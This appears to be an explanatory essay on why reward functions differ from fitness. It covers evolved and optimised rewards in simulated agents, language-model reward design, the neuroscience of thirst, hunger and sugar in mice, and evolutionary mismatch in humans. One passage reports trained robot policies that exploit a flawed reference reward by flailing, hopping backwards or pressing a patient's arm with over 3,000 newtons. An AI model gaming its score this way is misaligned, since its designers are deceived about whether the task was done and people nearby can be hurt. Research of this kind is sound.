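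Changing the learner can greatly change how reward functions rank. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions in Hungry-Thirsty at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. In a randomly chosen pair, the reward function that did better at 0.99 also did better at 0.8 only about 54 per cent of the time, barely more often than by chance. Agents trained with one reward function averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at 0.8, but only about 12,600 at 0.99. Changing the learning rate changed the rankings almost as much.

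Booth and colleagues also tried 107 reward functions with four learning algorithms. With two of the algorithms, the neural-network methods PPO and A2C, the simple fitness-based reward did best. Human participants wrote the reward functions, so a wider search might have found a better one. The agents also had a million steps to learn in, about 13 times as many as in the original experiment. Still, the result shows that a learner with enough experience may not need a proxy in the same world where a thirst penalty helped a weaker learner.

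These findings support the claim that the best reward depends on the learner, but they also limit what we can infer about real animals from the simulations. The value of 0.04 is right for one Q-learner in one world, and an animal's brain differs from that learner in much more than its discount factor.

### Food in place of offspring

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what a reward function could respond to. They included thirst where water mattered and the state of the boxes where boxes mattered. Sorg and colleagues chose rewards for novelty and for avoiding prediction errors because they expected these rewards to help with particular weaknesses. The search only had to find the right numbers. Evolution would also have to produce a nervous system that can detect thirst or its own mistakes before it could attach a reward to either.

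The searches also differ from natural selection. Singh and colleagues tested every combination on a list of values, and for the boxes world they chose the list after trying out various reward functions there. Natural selection has to start from the reward functions a population already has, and most small changes to them must do little harm. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the existing results "weak mitigation", meaning that they show only that helpful reward functions exist. Other researchers have looked for such functions with evolutionary searches.

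In most of these worlds, fitness is the amount of food eaten, which is their largest difference from biology. Singh and colleagues call food a stand-in for reproductive success and say they could have used births instead. But the agent with the best reward function in the foraging world eats about 400 times in its life, while an animal in a stable population has only one or two offspring that survive to breed.

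This gives fitness-based rewards an advantage in the comparison, because meals are much easier to learn from than births. If proxies still help an agent that is rewarded for every meal, they should help an animal that has so few births even more.

The experiments don't test whether births are too rare to learn from. The simulations' "fitness-based" agent is rewarded for food, which is already a proxy for a real animal, so the agent is more like an animal whose only drive is hunger. The simulations show why such an animal would do better with thirst or curiosity as well, but the explanation for why it has hunger instead of a desire for descendants depends on the separate argument about small samples.

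Frequent meals also make the search for a good reward function easier than it is for natural selection. If meals and births both come at random, the relative uncertainty in a count falls as the number of events rises. Judging a reward function equally precisely would take about 200 times as many lives with 2 births each as lives with 400 meals each. A thirst penalty slightly too large or too small would be easy to tell from the best one in the simulation, but chance could hide the difference in a small population of animals.

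## Reward functions found by evolution, gradients and language models

Singh and colleagues could test every reward function on their lists only because the lists were short. A reward function with ten adjustable numbers, each with 20 possible values, has about 10 trillion versions. The team had also chosen inputs, such as thirst, that they knew would matter. Other researchers have worked without one or both of these shortcuts. Some let reward functions evolve, some improved them with calculus, and recently many have asked language models to write them.

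### Inheriting a sense of what is good

In the oldest of these experiments, reported in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn with no score to maximise and natural selection as the only feedback. The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to shelter in. They died if they ran out of energy or health, and reproduced when they had plenty of energy.

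Each agent inherited two small neural networks, an action network that chose its moves and an evaluation network that rated its situation. If the rating rose after a move, learning made that move more likely in similar situations, and if it fell, less likely. Learning changed the action network but never the evaluation network, which therefore worked as an inherited reward function. Populations that both learned and evolved survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one.

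Ackley and Littman reported few of their settings and no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of population, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

| Population | Average survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
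| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The combination again did best, but lasted only 6 per cent longer than learning alone. Evolution alone did worse than walking at random, perhaps because 2,000 steps gave selection little time to work.

Ackley and Littman followed one successful population for much longer, over three million steps. According to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, its early members had to learn that plants were worth approaching, but later ones approached them from birth. Biologists call this the *Baldwin effect*. Good innate behaviour then shielded bad evaluation networks from selection. An agent that already behaves well gains little from a good reward function, so its reward function may deteriorate without being selected against.

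### When the inputs give nothing away

Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks had a large advantage. Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that these networks received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and that those two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced. Evolution therefore only had to attach a positive sign to each.

Batali and Grundy removed such clues. Their worlds have 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, and an agent senses only the number of its current state, in binary. Each state adds 1, 0 or −1 to the agent's fitness, but the agent never receives this number. It learns from an inherited reward network, and these networks evolve in a population of 60 agents over several hundred generations.

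Learning reliably helped in only one of three such worlds. In that world, each action moves the agent forward one to three states, and the fitness values repeat every four states. It ranked second of the three in how much choosing the right action mattered. So the success of an evolved reward function depends heavily on whether a network can easily learn the regularities in its world.

The output of reward networks that evolved successfully didn't match fitness exactly, even though fitness depended only on the state. Unfinished evolution could cause such a mismatch, but Batali and Grundy found that the distortions were systematic and often made good behaviour more likely. No researcher had suggested these proxy rewards through the choice of inputs.

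Learning from a proxy reward can also work against evolution. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) rewarded simulated agents for gaining energy, and the agents lost interest in mating. The problem disappeared when the researchers added a second reward, which they compared to an orgasm, for the act of mating. People noticed and added the missing drive here, but evolution can only spread such a drive if some individuals have it before the population dies out.

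### Breeding programs

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, returned to Hungry-Thirsty, the grid where an agent must drink before it can eat. He used *genetic programming*, which evolves small computer programs. Each program computes a reward from facts about the agent's situation. Agents learn from these rewards in a range of environments, and the programs whose agents eat most become the parents of the next generation.

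When a program's only inputs were hunger and thirst, the best evolved reward function beat the one from the exhaustive search, because evolution could produce values between those on the exhaustive search's list. Niekum then added the agent's position on the grid as an input. Progress was slower for about ten generations, but the final reward function was slightly better.

He also added two or four inputs that were random numbers. These slowed evolution relatively little, so the search could apparently separate useful inputs from useless ones. This answers part of the objection that researchers pick the right features in advance, although hunger and thirst were still among the available inputs.

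### Following the gradient

Evolution produces variations regardless of whether they help. A programmer who knows exactly how an agent learns can use calculus to find the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the reward function would raise fitness fastest.

*Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) describes a program that starts with random rewards and runs an agent through a lifetime with them. The program then works backwards through that life, calculating how slightly different rewards would have changed the agent's learned values, then its choices and finally its fitness. It adjusts the rewards accordingly and starts another life. In Hungry-Thirsty, this took over 100 rounds but only minutes of computing, and the resulting reward function did almost as well as the best one from the exhaustive search. If the agent never eats, however, the program can't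 calculate which changes would help and can only change the rewards at random, a weakness that matters for the comparison with nature.

Dabney and Barto also tested a correct value function, which shows how good each state is, as a reward function. In a grid with three rooms and one goal, an agent rewarded in this way did no better than an agent with random negative rewards. It had apparently found a loop of valuable states and had no reason to go on to the goal. In the same way, a child who received 0.9 for every moment on the path to the plum tree might never reach the plums. Rewarding the *change* in value, as potential-based shaping does, worked well.

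In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis improved an agent's reward function during the agent's lifetime. The agent uses its current reward function to plan a fixed number of steps ahead and usually takes the action that looks best. The program then scores that step by the designer's own measure of success. It calculates how each number in the reward function influenced recent choices, and shifts the numbers so that choices followed by a high score become more likely.

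They tested this in a version of the worm world in which the agent can see the worm, which is never more than 6 steps away. Every agent started with the designer's goal, eating worms, as its reward function. Agents that planned 6 steps ahead gained nothing from changing it. All the agents that planned fewer steps ahead did significantly better once their reward functions had moved away from that goal. So a search that starts from the fitness-based reward improves on it only when the agent is limited.

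In the same experiment, proxy rewards appeared even without hand-picked features. In one version, the reward function was a table with a separate number for every action in every situation, and agents of every planning depth approached the best possible score. In another, the reward function could use only a few hand-picked features, which were the designer's goal, a constant and how recently the agent had visited a place or taken an action there. The search then reached the best score sooner for agents that planned 3 to 5 steps ahead, but never reached it for agents that planned less far.

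Sorg and colleagues also gave some agents a false map that left out the walls between the corridors. With the full table of rewards, these agents still eventually reached the best score, but took more than ten times as long. The agents that planned furthest ahead learned most slowly because they relied most on the false map.

This method is a poor model of how drives evolved because it needs the designer's score throughout the agent's life. An animal whose score was its number of surviving offspring would get almost no feedback for adjusting its drives. Also, an agent that plans zero steps ahead takes whichever action has the highest reward, so its reward table is a policy.

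### Curiosity that nobody programmed

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) combined gradients with a search across many lives. Each agent begins life with a random policy and a newly drawn task, and learns only from the output of a reward network. After every few policy updates, the program calculates how a change to the reward network would have altered those updates and, through them, the task score over the whole life. It then adjusts the network to raise that score. When the life ends, the program discards the policy and passes only the reward network on to the next life.

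In one of their worlds, the goal is invisible and stays in the same place for an agent's lifetime of 200 attempts. The trained reward network rewarded agents for visiting new places until they found the goal, and then for going straight back to it. Standard hand-designed curiosity bonuses kept encouraging exploration after it had stopped being useful. Singh and colleagues had offered their foraging agent a ready-made reward for actions it hadn't taken recently, whereas here curiosity appeared without anyone having included it among the options.

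Another world contained a key and three boxes. The key was worth nothing, but an agent needed it to open a box, and the boxes were worth different amounts in each life. Agents that learned directly from the task score never learned to open any box. Agents with the trained reward network explored nearly optimally, because the network rewarded picking up the key. In a third world, the best and worst objects swapped values every 250 attempts. A few attempts before each swap, the network began to penalise agents for choosing the current best object, which made them readier to switch.

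A reward function needs a memory to do this. The reward network received the agent's whole history, and the agent performed much worse when Zheng and colleagues limited the network to the current moment. The network was therefore doing things we would normally assign to the learner, such as keeping track of which places the agent had already searched. An animal's critic would need similar access to memory to produce this kind of curiosity.

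Zheng and colleagues also compared inherited rewards with inherited policies, a choice that the optimal reward problem leaves open. On the original tasks, RL², a method that passes on a policy that can adapt during life, did better than the reward network. Its agents performed well from the start, while agents that inherited rewards had to learn how to act from scratch. But when the researchers swapped the agents' left and right controls, and up and down, the inherited policies did poorly and the inherited rewards remained useful. The rewards also helped agents that could move diagonally and agents that used a different learning algorithm. This supports Sorg's suggestion that rewards carry over to new conditions better than policies do, at least when the goal stays the same but the way to reach it changes. A growing animal is in roughly this position, because its body keeps changing while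 it still needs food.

### Language models as reward designers

Engineers who train simulated robots now often give the search to a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the loop that most of these methods share:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's code, and writes one or more reward functions as short programs.
2. The system checks that the programs run.
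3. It trains a policy with each reward function.
4. It scores the policies, either with a measure built into the simulator or by showing images of the robot to a model that judges them.
5. The language model sees how its reward functions did and writes new ones.

In one run of a method called Eureka, a language model wrote eight reward functions for training a robot arm to press a button. The policy trained on the best one succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best function and used the language model to write revisions of it.

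The study expresses 14 published methods in one framework and compares six of them on simulated robot tasks. A method called REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions instead of only the current winner, did best in three of the four groups of tasks. The other methods were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward function
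- giving the language model a summary of the results
- judging candidates by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work.

Nobody has to choose the features here, because the language model finds them in the description or the code. Unlike evolution, though, the model has learned from a great deal of human programming.

These searches also produce rewards that differ from the *reference reward* written by each simulator's designers, which the language model doesn't see. The researchers measured the distance between the reference reward and each round's best reward function, on a scale where 0 means that both lead to the same best policies and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On ten robot-arm tasks, four methods averaged between about 0.2 and 0.3. Over further rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose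 in 10. The distance also had almost no relation to how well the policy did. We should expect this if many different proxies can train the same behaviour.

### Faults in the score

A search can only improve what its score measures. Two of the study's tasks, walking and crawling, come from HumanoidBench, a set of tests for simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 trained policies, nine scored above 75 per cent on the reference reward, but people who watched the videos judged all nine unnatural, with robots flailing their limbs instead of walking or crawling as a person would.

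The only raters were two of the study's authors, who didn't know which method had produced each video. Overall, they agreed less about naturalness than about whether a robot had completed its task. For the humanoid robots, however, 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so other viewers would probably have rated those robots similarly.

The reference reward is at least partly at fault. The researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both scored about as well on it as the trained policies. Most of the methods used the reference reward to choose between candidate reward functions on these tasks, so they would have kept one that produced flailing if the flailing scored well. The study doesn't say which method produced each of the nine policies, and some may come from searches that relied on a model's judgement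 of the images instead of the reference reward.

Such a judge is least accurate on the most successful policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of these policies differed from the simulator's measure by about 0.42 on average, almost double its error on other policies. The human raters were off by about 0.23 at every level of success. A search that relies on this judge will therefore be least reliable at distinguishing good policies from very good ones.

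In another task, a robot arm scratched a patient's itch and scored well on the reference reward. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

### What to achieve, and how to achieve it

In the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to reward an agent for achieving a goal, not for taking steps towards it. A chess program should receive reward for winning, not for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The agents that gathered energy and stopped mating failed in the same way.

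Singh, Barto and colleagues argued the opposing case in 2010. They separate the designer's goal from the agent's reward, which the advice treats as the same thing. Rewarding an intermediate step may be the only way to get the result the designer wants from a limited agent. A learner rewarded only for the final result can fail as the agents did that never opened a box, because nothing rewarded them for picking up the key.

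(Zheng and colleagues also write of "what" and "how", but they mean the difference between rewards and policies. A reward for picking up the key counts as "what" in their sense, while Sutton and Barto's advice would class it as "how".)

The two positions conflict less when a search chooses the reward. Rewarding captures is dangerous because the agent may lose games without anyone noticing. A search that scores each reward function by games won would count those losses against it, and so would drop or reduce the reward for captures. The advice then applies to the score that guides the search, which should measure what the designer wants, while the rewards can be whatever produces it.

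Even so, what to do can be hard to separate from how to do it. Walking is a way of moving, so asking a robot to walk already specifies how it should move. The reference reward for walking combined an upright posture, a forward speed of about one metre per second and low effort, but a robot could earn most of it by hopping backwards.

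## What drives track in real animals and people

Biologists can't observe an animal's reward function directly, so they infer it from nerves, genes and behaviour. The evidence from nerves has improved a great deal since about 2015. Researchers can now engineer one type of neuron in a mouse to glow when active. An optical fibre in the brain records the glow, second by second, while the mouse eats and drinks.

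### Thirst

An animal gets thirsty when its blood becomes too concentrated, and drinking dilutes the blood again. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain region that monitors the blood's concentration, volume and pressure. These neurons become active in a dehydrated mouse and make it drink. If they tracked only the blood, they would stay active until the body had absorbed the water.

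Thirst can fade before drinking changes the concentration of the blood. When five mice got water back after a night without it, activity in the neurons that drive thirst began to fall at the first lick and was well down within a minute. It levelled off whenever a mouse paused, and the mouse stopped drinking once the activity was back to normal. Blood samples still showed no change in concentration after five minutes. When the researchers silenced the neurons with light, dehydrated mice stopped drinking, and they started again about two minutes after the light went off.

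Something sensed in the mouth must quiet the thirst neurons. The sight of water had no effect on them, and neither did several hundred licks at an empty bottle. Concentrated salt water, which makes dehydration worse, at first quieted them just as fast as fresh water, and their activity climbed again only after about a minute. Cold water had a larger effect per lick than warm water. Even cold, dry metal in the mouth quieted them, which may be why thirsty rodents lick cold metal. Thirst is therefore two steps removed from fitness, since a cool liquid in the mouth is only a sign that water will reach the blood, which is itself only a means to leaving descendants.

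Newer work from the same laboratory suggests that the mouth's lasting effect on thirst is learned rather than wired in by selection. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) studied sham drinking, in which an animal takes in water without becoming rehydrated. At first this quieted the thirst neurons for tens of minutes, in proportion to the amount of water. After repeated sham drinking the lasting effect faded, as a learned response does when the reward no longer follows. The built-in part of thirst quenching presumably lies in the sensors that measure the blood.

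Liu and colleagues describe a learned prediction of the body's future state that acts on the drive itself. Part of the critic, the machinery that computes reward, therefore seems to learn, which complicates the view that an animal's values change with experience while its reward function stays the same for life.

### Hunger

A mouse's hunger depends on a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, called AgRP neurons after a protein they make. Researchers can make a full mouse eat voraciously by switching them on. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) found that the activity of these neurons fell as soon as a hungry mouse was presented with food. They had expected it to fall gradually as the mouse filled its stomach.

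The researchers fasted ten mice overnight and then put a pellet of ordinary chow in the cage. The neurons' glow dropped by 37 per cent within five minutes, and 96 per cent of the change came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect. Peanut butter reduced the glow by 54 per cent in the fasted mice and by 24 per cent even in well-fed mice, whose neurons did not respond to chow.

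Each mouse responded in its first trial, without training. The response may still have been learned, because laboratory mice eat chow from an early age. The review *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* notes that cues for food quiet the hunger neurons only after an animal has learned the association. Chocolate is harder to explain this way, because it was new to the mice and still triggered the response the first time, though the response became more than twice as fast by the fourth trial. Perhaps mice respond innately to the smell of sugar or fat, or perhaps these mice generalised from foods they knew. *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* reports that mice exposed during development to sensory cues associated with fat had altered hunger-neuron activity as adults.

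Hunger can also rise before an animal needs food. Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, took food away at the start of the night, when mice normally eat. Hunger neurons became much more active within an hour, although three hormones that reflect the body's energy state (ghrelin, insulin and leptin) had not yet changed significantly. The signal came at least partly from a neighbouring group of neurons, which the researchers think respond when a mouse looks for food and doesn't find it. Silencing that group long-term made mice eat less.

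None of this yet explains how hunger makes food rewarding, and two earlier findings seemed to conflict. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) reported that mice avoided having their hunger neurons switched on, so hunger appeared to work as a punishment that eating removes. But *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* traced eating to a reward that outlasts the neurons' activity. Thirst neurons had no such after-effect, since stimulating them for an hour before water arrived did not make mice drink more.

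Hunger can be unpleasant in itself and still make eating more rewarding. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) switched on hunger neurons while measuring dopamine, the chemical most closely associated with reward learning. Average dopamine levels did not rise when there was no food around. When food appeared, the dopamine response was much larger than usual, while the response to cocaine was smaller.

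When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared, mice ate less over the next half-hour, but silencing them from the tenth to the fifteenth minute made no difference. The mice's dopamine response to a new kind of chocolate-flavoured pellet was modest at first and much larger once they had some experience of it. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* found a similar selectivity for cues, with artificial hunger strengthening dopamine responses to signals for food.

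### Reward as the reduction of a deficit

In Hull's theory of motivation, reward is whatever reduces a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward function that a reinforcement learner can use. They describe the body as a list of quantities, such as water, glucose and temperature, each with a target value, or *setpoint*. The drive D is a measure of how far the body is from its setpoints:

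D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, and hᵢ* is its setpoint. The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive grows. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose water is an animal's only need, with n = 4 and m = 2, so that the drive is the square of the deficit. The table shows the reward for drinking one unit of water.

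| Water deficit | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same drink is very rewarding to a thirsty animal and slightly unpleasant to one that has had enough. Other needs also affect the reward. If the animal with a water deficit of 5 is also 5 units short of food, the formula gives a reward of only about 5.7 for the drink. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with evidence that one strong need reduces the motivation to satisfy others, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

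They also prove that an animal which maximises this reward, with discounting, keeps its body as close to the setpoints as it can. A version with separate time steps shows why. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives that follow, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it can raise the total only by keeping later deficits small. Without discounting, the total would depend only on the first and last states of the body, so an animal would have no reason to avoid a week of dehydration that it made up for at the end.

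The formula looks like potential-based shaping, with −D as the potential, but it lacks the factor γ in front of the new potential. The omission is essential because, with γ included, every term after D₀ would cancel and the animal would be indifferent between drinking and dying of thirst.

Learning from fitness is hard partly because an animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it. A graded deficit also eases this problem, since every step towards danger brings a small punishment. In one simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent with no prior knowledge started 30 units from its setpoint and moved one unit at a time. It never went more than 40 units from the setpoint in a million steps. The thirst penalty that emerged in Hungry-Thirsty served a different purpose, because thirst couldn't kill an agent there.

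A real animal can't wait for digestion before it learns from a meal. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain replaces K, the true effect of the food, with an estimate based on its taste, smell and feel in the mouth. They support this with an older experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in another. Only the group that received water in the mouth learned to peck the yellow key. The estimate also explains why saccharin is appealing, since it tastes as if it will reduce a deficit but contains no energy.

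The model has since had trouble explaining how animals know when to stop eating or drinking. It makes satiation depend only on what the body has received, but sham drinking can suppress thirst for tens of minutes without rehydrating the animal. The basic reward function also fails to predict overeating, because it makes an animal stop at its setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin correct this by adding a bonus, T, for very tasty food, so the model describes overeating only with a term added for that purpose. In the example above, with a bonus of 4 per unit, an animal that cared only about the next mouthful would go two units past its setpoint.

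The general idea has held up better than these details. The 2023 paper *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to animals that lack salt, whose dopamine responses depend on both the taste of salt and the need for it. In the terms of the optimal-reward argument, selection adjusts the setpoints and exponents in the formula, which has no term for fitness.

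### Sweetness and sugar

What feels like one pleasure can come from several separate signals, as with sugar. Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, gave mice one bottle of glucose solution and one of an artificial sweetener, at strengths that mice initially find equally attractive. The mice drank from both at first, but after 48 hours they drank almost entirely from the sugar bottle. Mice that lacked the sweet taste receptor made the same switch.

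The second signal comes from the gut. Sugar in the intestine activates fibres of the vagus nerve, which runs to the brainstem. When Tan and colleagues silenced the brainstem neurons that respond to sugar, mice still preferred both sugar and sweetener solutions to plain water, but they never learned to prefer sugar to sweetener. The gut reward can therefore be removed while the taste reward remains.

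Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, identified cells in the gut lining that distinguish sugar from sweetener. They silenced these cells in mice by shining light into the intestine through a flexible fibre. Under the light, eight mice that had preferred sugar took only 59 per cent of their drink from the sugar bottle, compared with 91 per cent for control mice, whose cells the light could not silence. The preference returned when the light was off.

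It is less clear what the gut signal tracks. Tan and colleagues found that mice also came to prefer a modified form of glucose that the body can't use for energy. Fructose, which does provide energy, did not activate the glucose-sensitive nerve cells. This suggests that the gut detects a particular molecule rather than calories. But *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* reports that mice came to like a flavour much more when it accompanied real glucose than when it accompanied the modified form. Only real glucose raised dopamine when the researchers infused it into the vein that carries blood from the gut to the liver. So there is probably a third signal that depends on the body's use of the sugar.

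Selection seems to have given mice several proxies for energy that fail under different conditions. Sweetener fools the tongue, but within two days mice learn from gut signals to choose the bottle with sugar. Modified glucose partly fools the gut too. Overlapping proxies can together track their target much better than any one alone. The 2026 review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that these animal results don't establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

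### Species that lost or regained a sweet tooth

Cats don't care for sugar because they can't build a working sweet receptor. In 2005 the geneticist Xia Li and colleagues found that a deletion had removed 247 letters of DNA from the cat's gene for one half of the receptor. Tigers and cheetahs have the same defect. Several other meat-eating mammals have lost the receptor through different mutations, which suggests that the gene tends to decay in animals for which sweetness no longer predicts a useful meal. A chance mutation could also have come first and pushed some ancestor towards meat.

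Birds as a group lack the same gene, but hummingbirds live largely on nectar and strongly prefer sugar water to plain water. Maude Baldwin and colleagues showed in 2014 that hummingbirds detect sugar with the receptor that other vertebrates use to taste savoury amino acids. Mutations in the hummingbird line changed the receptor's shape so that sugars activate it.

A receptor only determines which molecules trigger a nerve signal, so these are not strictly changes to a reward function. Whether the animal then approaches, spits or does nothing depends on where the signal goes. Ken Mueller and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 by putting a receptor for a bitter substance into the sweet-sensing cells of mice, which became strongly attracted to the substance. In hummingbirds, the savoury receptor probably already fed into circuits that make birds keep eating, so a mutation that made it respond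 to sugar would have made sugar attractive without any new wiring in the brain.

Some changes in reward are much easier to evolve than others. A few mutations can attach an existing reward to a new molecule. A reward for something no receptor detects, such as the number of one's living cousins, has no such starting point.

### What a genome can attach a reward to

Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, turned this difficulty into a general argument in his 2022 essay *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. People learn concepts such as death or family. Where and how the brain stores each concept depends on experience, which comes after the genome is fixed. To make thoughts about grandchildren rewarding directly, genes would have to specify a connection to a pattern of neurons that does not yet exist. Turner compares this with searching a trained artificial neural network for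 its concept of a tree, which is hard even for researchers who can inspect every connection. He concludes that genes can specify senses, reflexes, simple rewards and learning rules, and that complex human values must grow out of these.

If he is right, proxies have another cause besides the slowness of learning from births. A woman may know exactly how many grandchildren she has, but her reward circuits have no inborn access to that knowledge, so selection can't simply make a higher number rewarding.

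Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, divides the brain along similar lines. In his account, the cortex and some other regions learn from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a steering system that genes specify in detail. *Reward Function Design* uses a spider to illustrate the limits of this system. Genes can build a circuit that detects a large spider in view, but not one that detects the belief that a spider is somewhere under the bed, even though both situations are dangerous. If only the visible spider brought a negative reward, a learner would eventually discover that it could avoid that reward by shutting its eyes.

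Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this problem with a learned predictor that feeds into the reward circuit. The inborn detector trains the predictor whenever a spider is in view. The predictor also responds to related thoughts, such as the belief about the bed, so these thoughts can trigger a real negative reward. He thinks much of human social life works this way. For example, someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment gets a reward from the thought alone.

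There is good evidence for learned signals of this kind in mice, at least for food and water. Learned cues for food quiet hunger neurons, and thirst neurons respond to a learned sign of rehydration. The evidence doesn't extend to compliments. The thirst experiments also suggest a problem for Byrnes's account, because the learned signal faded when rehydration stopped following it. A fear of unseen spiders should fade too, unless a spider sometimes appears or the brain protects some predictions from unlearning.

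Turner's argument faces two objections. One is that learned concepts don't settle in arbitrary places in the brain. Writing is far too recent for selection to have built a reading area, yet in most literate adults the same small patch on the left side of the brain responds to written words. Genes might exploit regularities like this one. But that patch contains a huge number of neurons, so knowing roughly where it is would not be nearly enough to form a connection to the word "grandchild".

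The stronger objection is that genes may not need the concept. Siblings who have children together risk passing on harmful genes, and although a child can't perceive relatedness, it can perceive who shares its home. Unrelated children who grew up in the same nursery groups on Israeli kibbutzim rarely married each other, as if they were siblings. Turner's main point still holds, since the genes again rely on a cue rather than the concept, but the example shows how much a well-chosen cue can achieve.

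### When the cue and fitness come apart

A cue that worked for ancestors can fail when something new resembles it. In 1983 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia that tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. Females of the species are large, brown and shiny, with a dimpled surface. The bottles had the same color and shine, but were larger and had rows of small bumps near the base. Males clung to them in the sun, and ants attacked at least one. The males didn't leave because they respond to color, shine and texture and can't perceive eggs.

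Artificial sweeteners break the link between taste and energy. Cheap sugar does supply energy, so the tongue and the gut both signal accurately, but more energy no longer means more surviving children. Better sugar detection therefore wouldn't help. According to Tan and colleagues, average sugar consumption in the United States has grown from under 10 pounds a person a year in the 1800s to over 100.

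Contraception is the most direct case, since it lets people have sex without having children. South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, about a third of the rate that would keep the population stable. Contraceptive technology can't be the whole explanation, because French birth rates fell through the nineteenth century, long before the pill. People also want children for their own sake, and in European surveys most say they would like about two. A very strong wish for children may never have needed to evolve, because sex produced them and affection for babies kept them alive.

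Selection has had little time to respond to the pill, which arrived in 1960, two or three generations ago. In the made-up example, the taste for the better diet took about 96 generations to spread.

### Adaptation executors and fitness maximisers

Researchers who study human evolution have argued for decades about how to describe such cases. Tooby and Cosmides wrote in 1992 that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers", not as fitness maximisers. On their view, a person carries out inherited programs that promoted reproduction in the past, whatever those programs lead to now. Donald Symons, an anthropologist who agreed, argued that if men wanted to maximise their fitness, they would compete fiercely to donate to sperm banks.

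Human behavioural ecologists measured whether people behave in ways that raise their reproductive success, without asking what people want. In the 1970s William Irons found that richer families among the Yomut Turkmen of Iran had more surviving children. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder found that Kipsigis men in Kenya with more land had more wives and more children. In 2016 Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined results from 33 non-industrial societies and found an average correlation of 0.19 between men's status and their reproductive success.

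A correlation of 0.19 is modest, accounting for less than 4 per cent of the differences between men. But selection can act on a small advantage that lasts for many generations, so the finding makes it plausible that a desire for status spread because it led to more children. It doesn't show that anyone is maximising fitness, because an adaptation executor with a drive for status would produce the same correlation wherever status still brought wives and food. To tell the two views apart, researchers need places where the link between status and reproduction has weakened.

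In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining argued that socially successful people in modern rich countries no longer have more children than others, and called this the central problem for evolutionary theories of human behaviour. But later studies found that in several of these countries, men with higher incomes have somewhat more children, largely because fewer of them stay childless. Even so, people who could afford to raise six or eight children almost never do.

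In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson studied records of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. They found that smaller families led to better-educated and richer descendants over four generations, but not to more descendants. This is evidence against the argument that small families are a long-term strategy for maximising fitness. On that argument, parents with two children can give each one more education and money, and might have more great-grandchildren as a result.

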